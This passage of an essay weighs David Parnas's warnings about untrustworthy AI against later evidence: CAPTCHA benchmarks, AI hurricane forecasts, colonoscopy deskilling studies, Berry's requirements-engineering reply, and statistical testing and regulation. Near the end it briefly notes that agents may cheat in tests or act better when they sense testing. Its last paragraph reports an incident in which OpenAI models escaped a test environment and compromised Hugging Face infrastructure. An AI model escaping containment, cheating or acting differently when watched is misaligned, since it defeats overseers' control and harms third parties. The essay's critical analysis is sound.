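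Parnas's claim about character recognition has failed just as clearly. He wrote that the problem "has not been solved" and cited as evidence CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. His example asked the visitor to type four distorted letters. He made the same point in 2018, saying that "Captchas work."

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, including sliding a piece into place and clicking on icons in a given order. Four models transcribed distorted text correctly every time, a fifth managed 97.75 percent, and the other three scored between 42 and 83 percent. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90 percent across the ten kinds but 62 percent on harder versions of five of them. When the researchers also checked whether its clicks and drags were consistent with really solving the puzzle, its score on eight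 kinds fell from 88 to 24 percent. Websites can therefore still stop some programs by watching how they move a pointer, even if the programs can read distorted text.

The individual scores support Parnas more than the averages do. On a puzzle that requires restoring scrambled tiles, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 96.5 percent of the time on a clean page, every time on a cluttered page, and never when the researchers also checked its moves. Some of the variation is probably chance, since GPT-5.4 did better on this puzzle with the extra check than without it, even though the check can only turn a success into a failure. But a drop from 96.5 percent to zero is too large to attribute to chance, and a user who had seen only the first two results would not have expected it.

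### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a better test of Parnas's preference for physical models than a building's heating, because its physical models are so good. Supercomputers solve the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics that govern the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model instead learns from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for cyclones in 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

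The model has since done well on storms that formed after it was built. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reviewed the 2026 season up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model's track forecasts were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model, and beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 percent at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as the official ones. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that in October conventional models first showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model showed it heading from the start for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

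Parnas was wrong to expect that learned programs would generally do worse than programs based on physics. He compared learning to a hiker who always walks uphill and may end up on a foothill far below the peak. Learning can get stuck in this way, but the foothill may still be higher than any point other methods have reached. Physics is still needed, however. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center pointed out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models provided the baseline on which the AI models trained.

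These results do not refute Parnas's other claim, that the makers of such programs cannot say in advance when they will fail. The European weather centre's AI model forecast storm tracks very well in 2025. But Local 10 reports that its forecasts of storm strength were worse than using historical averages, so its accuracy on tracks was no guide to its accuracy on strength. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction, which cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms.

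Meteorologists disagree about how far Parnas's warning about unusual situations applies to record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes how one group found that physics-based models predict record heat, cold and wind better than AI models do, while another found AI models marginally better on the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI models miss far fewer heat records than the European physics-based model. It does not rule out that AI models have trouble with conditions beyond their training data, and it leaves the question open for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones and found that the two in operational use improved on physics-based forecasts more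 near cyclones than globally.

The newer evidence mostly favours AI, but all of it comes from scoring forecasts of past weather. Nobody has derived a limit, from the programs themselves, on how wrong they could be about a storm unlike any on record. Physical models have no such limit either, because they approximate clouds and other processes too small for their grids. But the laws of physics still hold in a record heatwave, which is a reason to expect physical models to work there, though it doesn't prove that they will.

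Parnas wrote that we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works. By that standard, nobody should trust DeepMind's model. Physical models need fine detail to forecast a storm's strength, but DeepMind's uses grid squares 28 kilometres wide, and Google DeepMind says it is an open research question why the forecasts are so accurate. Forecasters use the model but compare it with others and with live measurements from aircraft and satellites. They also smooth out its jumps because, Brown says, individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate.

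### Depending on programs that almost always work

Parnas feared that people who come to depend on a program will be unable to manage without it. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

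Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

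This is limited evidence. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or not, so other changes between the two periods may have affected the result. For example, the number of examinations nearly doubled because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

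With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still a lower rate than before they began using AI. Perhaps relying on AI hurt their performance more than the AI helped it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Later research has not confirmed the decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years, where half of the examination units used AI. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

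Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

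These results may be compatible with the Polish ones. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for months, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its system for good, but Parnas was worried about a device that fails when people are used to having it, and the Polish arrangement is closer to that.

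There is less evidence here on whether doctors overlook the AI's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. Both experiments fit Parnas's warning, though neither measured harm to patients.

Even if the warning is right, a hospital has to weigh it against the benefit of the device when it works. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found significantly higher adenoma detection with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that earlier trials might exaggerate the benefit, because using AI had made the doctors worse at the examinations they did without it. That objection applies less to the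 American study, which compared 42 hospitals that had received the devices with 97 control hospitals.

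## Replies to Parnas and his later statements, 2018 to 2025

Few people have answered Parnas in print. Uri Kartoun, a reader in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so in a 2018 letter, which appears in Communications of the ACM's *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*. Kartoun wanted computer scientists to develop an equation, modelled on Drake's equation, to estimate the risk of AI before the technology becomes widespread. Drake's equation multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the share of stars with planets to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy could communicate with us. Kartoun did not suggest what the factors for AI would be. He also thought that the simplest tools might be riskier than any "undefined super AI", since swords, rope and horses had allowed a few leaders to control vast populations.

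Kartoun attributed to Parnas the fear that AI could make people superfluous. Parnas replied that he had mentioned other people's fear of this but did not share it. His own concern was that programs designed by AI methods would be untrustworthy. As for the equation, he wrote that without a definition of AI "no formula can reliably predict the risk of using it".

Parnas was right about AI as a category, because the term has too many meanings for a single number to describe the risk of all of them. His 2018 slides list five, including automation in general, programs that appear intelligent, and "a lazy way to solve a problem". But an engineer can estimate how often a particular program fails without deciding whether it is AI, and the most substantial reply to Parnas is about estimates of this kind.

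Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, made a similar argument in a column for Communications of the ACM. He cited Parnas's resignation from the missile-defence panel as an example of how scientists should warn the public, but did not mention the 2017 essay. Meyer had been invited to sign a petition against autonomous weapons and was surprised that it did not mention the risk that the weapons "might just go awry". He wrote that the worst risk of AI is "stuff that does not work". His example was Google Translate, which gave the same English translation for two Russian sentences, one meaning that Aleksey loves Natasha and the other that she loves him. Language models no longer make this mistake, so the example is dated, but his point about weapons doesn't depend on it.

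### Programs that surprise their developers

In December 2018 Ted Lewis and Peter Denning asked in the magazine how anyone could trust neural networks in medical diagnosis or in systems that aim weapons. According to *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019), they answered that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training data, but that critical systems will also receive inputs that are not in that data.

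Parnas thought the problem was wider than neural networks. *Origins of RE for AI* (Berry, 2023) quotes a letter from the August 2019 issue in which Parnas wrote that the dangers exist "whenever a program's precise behavior is not known to its developers". He had heard researchers say with apparent pride that their devices sometimes surprised them, and thought a good engineer would be ashamed. He argued that in safety-critical applications, developers must know exactly what their product will do in all possible circumstances, but admitted that they rarely do because the systems they build are so complex and badly structured.

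This extends the charge from heuristic programs to most large programs. Taken literally, however, it requires the wrong kind of knowledge. Developers need to know that the result will be acceptable, and they can sometimes know this without predicting the program's behaviour in detail. For example, a mathematician can rely on a proof written by a language model if it has passed a proof checker, even with no idea beforehand what the model would write. Conversely, the developers of a route-finder that always goes to the nearest town next know exactly what it will do, but it still returns bad routes. Parnas probably meant something like knowing that the result will be acceptable, since his rule for heuristics already allows unpredictable choices that cannot spoil the result.

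For a neural network that works without such a check, the obvious way to gain this knowledge is to study the network's internal computations. Interpretability researchers do this and can explain some of what a large model does, but nobody can fully explain how one works. Developers of these models therefore cannot meet Parnas's 2019 standard. A partial explanation may help them find some failures, but it does not reveal the conditions under which the others will occur.

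### Berry's reply

Daniel Berry of the University of Waterloo, who quoted the letter, has written the fullest reply to Parnas. His field is requirements engineering (the "RE" in the reply's title), the practice of working out what a program is supposed to do. Berry shared much of Parnas's alarm. He wrote that people are giving AI systems the power to act faster and on a larger scale than humans, with no way to guarantee that they will act better.

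But Berry also wanted to know what a specification for such a system would look like. In 2019 he asked the AI doctoral students in his graduate seminar, who listed properties that any program should have, such as correctness and reliability. When he asked one of them how developers know that their system is correct, the student replied that they don't, that it probably isn't, and that they keep revising it until its measured performance is good enough. Berry asked how they know when it is good enough, and the student answered, "We guess!"

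Berry started from a formula that Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson had published in 1997:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for domain knowledge, what the designers assume about the world in which the program will run. S is the specification, which describes how the program behaves where it meets that world. R stands for the requirements, the effect people want the program to have. The symbol ⊢ means that D and S together imply R.

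For a traffic light, R might be that cars on crossing roads do not collide, and S that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. S does not imply R by itself, because a driver may ignore a red light. The designers also need D, which is that drivers obey the lights and their cars work properly. D is never perfectly true. Perhaps 99.99 percent of drivers stop at a red light, so nobody can prove that a real junction will have no collisions. Berry's slides mention making D unnecessary by having steel walls pop up when the light turns red.

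Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, an essay on AI and software engineering, describe an accident in which D was false. In 1993 a Lufthansa plane overran a runway in Warsaw, and two people died. The software that controlled reverse thrust used wheel speed to detect that the plane had landed, but on the wet runway the wheels slid over the water instead of turning fast enough. A program can satisfy its specification and still fail when D is false.

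Conventional software therefore already depends on facts about the world. The designers of a simple traffic-light controller can at least prove that their program satisfies S, but Berry argues that the developers of a learned program cannot do even that. A program that finds stop signs in photographs, for example, takes a grid of coloured dots as input, and nobody can say precisely which patterns of dots show a stop sign. The developers instead give the program labelled examples and test it to find out how well it does. This makes S an empirical claim, like D and R, and Berry concludes that "logic plays almost no part" in checking such a system.

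His slides give a slightly different reason, that AI systems behave stochastically (partly at random). But a detector that always gives the same answer for the same photograph is just as hard to specify.

Berry thought that Parnas should accept this situation and change what counts as a specification. He had proposed in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a specification for an AI system should state which measures of performance to use, which values are acceptable, and how people will use the system, since that use determines which errors matter. Developers would then test the hypothesis that the system behaves as specified and report how confident they are in the result.

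Berry illustrates this with 1,000 photographs, 200 of which contain a stop sign. A program selects 400 photographs, and 190 of them contain a stop sign. Its recall, the share of the stop-sign photographs that it finds, is 190/200 = 95 percent. Its precision, the share of its selections that are right, is 190/400 = 47.5 percent.

Whether this is good enough depends on the use. If the program is collecting training images, people can look through the 400 photographs and throw out the wrong ones, which is much less work than looking through all 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, and a program that detected so many nonexistent stop signs would keep braking for no reason and cause rear-end collisions. Berry suggests the car's program should do at least as well as people, whose recall and precision he guesses to be about 99 percent.

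If the photographs are a random sample of those the program will be given, finding 190 of 200 signs gives a 95 percent confidence interval for recall of about 91 to 97 percent, which is below Berry's figure for people. Even finding all 200 would not have been enough, because it would show with 95 percent confidence only that recall is above 98.5 percent. To establish 99 percent, the program would have to find 299 signs without missing one.

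Berry claims that a car whose program matches people on both measures will have no more accidents at this task than a human driver. This doesn't follow, because two detectors with equal recall can differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes are. A driver who misses a sign at first may notice it a moment later, while a program may miss the same sign in every image. If thousands of cars run the same program, they may all miss it.

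He also overstates what Parnas wanted when he speaks of an "unrealistic hope of prohibiting AIs altogether". In his slides, Parnas tells buyers that a product labelled AI may be good and that they should ask about its method. He also accepts AI where a wrong answer does no harm.

Berry answers the complaint that AI developers have nothing to judge their programs against, but he deals less well with the complaint that they cannot say when a program will fail. The ten photographs that the program missed might have nothing in common, or they might all show signs partly covered by snow. Recall is 95 percent either way, but in the second case nobody should use the program in winter. Developers could report separate figures for snow, darkness and heavy rain, which would come close to stating a domain of applicability, but they would first have to think of these conditions and then collect enough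 photographs of each.

### How much testing can establish

If a program fails on average once in 1,000 uses, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. With a higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. So if a program passes all 3,000 trials, its makers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 0.1 percent of the time.

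That may be good enough for a program that sorts photographs, but it is a poor guarantee for one that applies a car's brakes many times a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the makers would need about three million trials without a failure. If they then retrain the program, the old trials no longer count unless the makers can show that retraining did not affect the results. Kang and Shaw point out that AI components are retrained regularly, so their behaviour changes without notice.

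The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and ordinary users will rarely see it fail. But a hostile user who finds one of those inputs can enter it every time. Statistical testing would therefore have been little help with the missile-defence software, because the enemy would have chosen the inputs. It also would not have protected the drawing program Parnas examined in 1967 against "antagonistic users".

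In *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (1990), Parnas, John van Schouwen and Shu Po Kwan recommended statistical testing for safety-critical software, but as an addition to precise documentation and careful inspection of the program. Developers can document and inspect a neural network's training, but they cannot inspect the finished network in the way Parnas had in mind, so testing has to provide most of the evidence.

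Realistic trials are especially hard to design for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If a tester ran two agents many times in the same 25 scenarios, and one cheated in 1 percent of runs and the other in 60 percent, a difference that large would help anyone choosing between them.

The two rates would be much weaker evidence of how often either agent will cheat in someone's office. Running a scenario many times gives a precise rate for that scenario, but there are only 25 scenarios, and users will give the agents other tasks. An agent may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. A stop-sign detector does not have this problem, and more runs of the same scenarios will not solve it.

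### Software that never had a specification

An essay by Eunsuk Kang and Mary Shaw, software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains an objection to the standard Parnas sets, though it does not mention him. According to Kang and Shaw, software engineering has an "origin myth" in which professional programmers write code to satisfy a formal specification and then verify that it is correct. Much conventional software never had such a specification. People often discover what they want from a program only by building a first version, and nobody agrees on how to define many social problems or what would count as solving them.

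Kang and Shaw would judge software by its fitness for purpose. How much evidence this requires depends on how serious a failure would be and how closely people supervise the program. A formal proof is worthwhile when a failure would be serious and the program runs unsupervised. When failures are minor and people check the results, the error rates of generative AI may be tolerable. They add that proving programs correct would not prevent most accidents. A National Academies study attributed only 3 percent of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poor understanding of the requirements and usability problems.

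This objection is strong against the demand that developers know exactly what every program will do, but much weaker against Parnas's warnings about critical software, because Kang and Shaw largely share them. They expect generative AI to play only a limited part in safety-critical functions until there are proper safeguards. Parnas also already varies his demands with the consequences of failure. For example, he accepts AI in a personal assistant.

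Kang and Shaw disagree more with Parnas about supervision. They count human checking as a protection, while he expects people to become dependent on a program that almost always works. If he is right, the protection weakens as the program improves. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether he is right, so it would be rash to exempt a program from stricter tests just because a person is supposed to be watching it.

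### Rules for all critical software

Parnas discussed regulation in a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa on 30 April 2025. In the abstract, Parnas (2025) wrote that AI software "has always been, and always will be, untrustworthy", and that it will be very difficult to regulate AI software as such. He called for stricter regulation of all software that is important to its users. He argued that safety rules for critical software will also protect people against dangerous AI.

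The first claim is too sweeping, because a language model combined with a proof checker satisfies Parnas's own rule for heuristics. The second claim fits his answer to Kartoun. A law about AI has to define AI, and Parnas had pointed out as early as 1985 that people stop calling a program AI once they understand it. A rule about programs that control pacemakers avoids this problem and also covers badly written conventional programs. The second claim also fits a remark in his 2018 slides that the right question is whether "the use of this machine, in this situation" is moral.

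Parnas proposed properties to require of all critical computer systems. The abstract does not list them, but his earlier slides on certifying software give an idea of his approach. Parnas (2011) thought certification must begin with a good, well-documented design, and that examining only the finished product is "doomed to failure". He wanted the certifiers to be independent of the design team. He also preferred that they approve the design before anyone wrote code, though he noted that nobody could enforce this.

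General safety standards already make demands of this kind, and AI can have difficulty meeting them even when they don't mention it. One example is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, says that the standard's part on software has more than 50 documentation requirements, and that code "developed" by a language model cannot satisfy them. That may change, because AI systems now write machine-checked proofs. Learned components are a harder case. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) says it is an open question how to verify and validate them in safety-critical applications. Until someone answers it, a strict rule for all critical software would exclude many of them.

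Others have since called for regulating software in general. In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Warden (2026) expects the public to eventually hold software companies to account, as it does companies in other industries. He wants engineers to propose a framework before outsiders dictate one.

Unlike Parnas's approach, the European Union's AI Act defines AI and places duties on the companies that develop or use it, although many of these duties also depend on how it is used. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the European AI Office. A law limited to critical software, such as software that runs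 hospitals or power stations, would have applied only if it also counted the testing of powerful models as a critical use.
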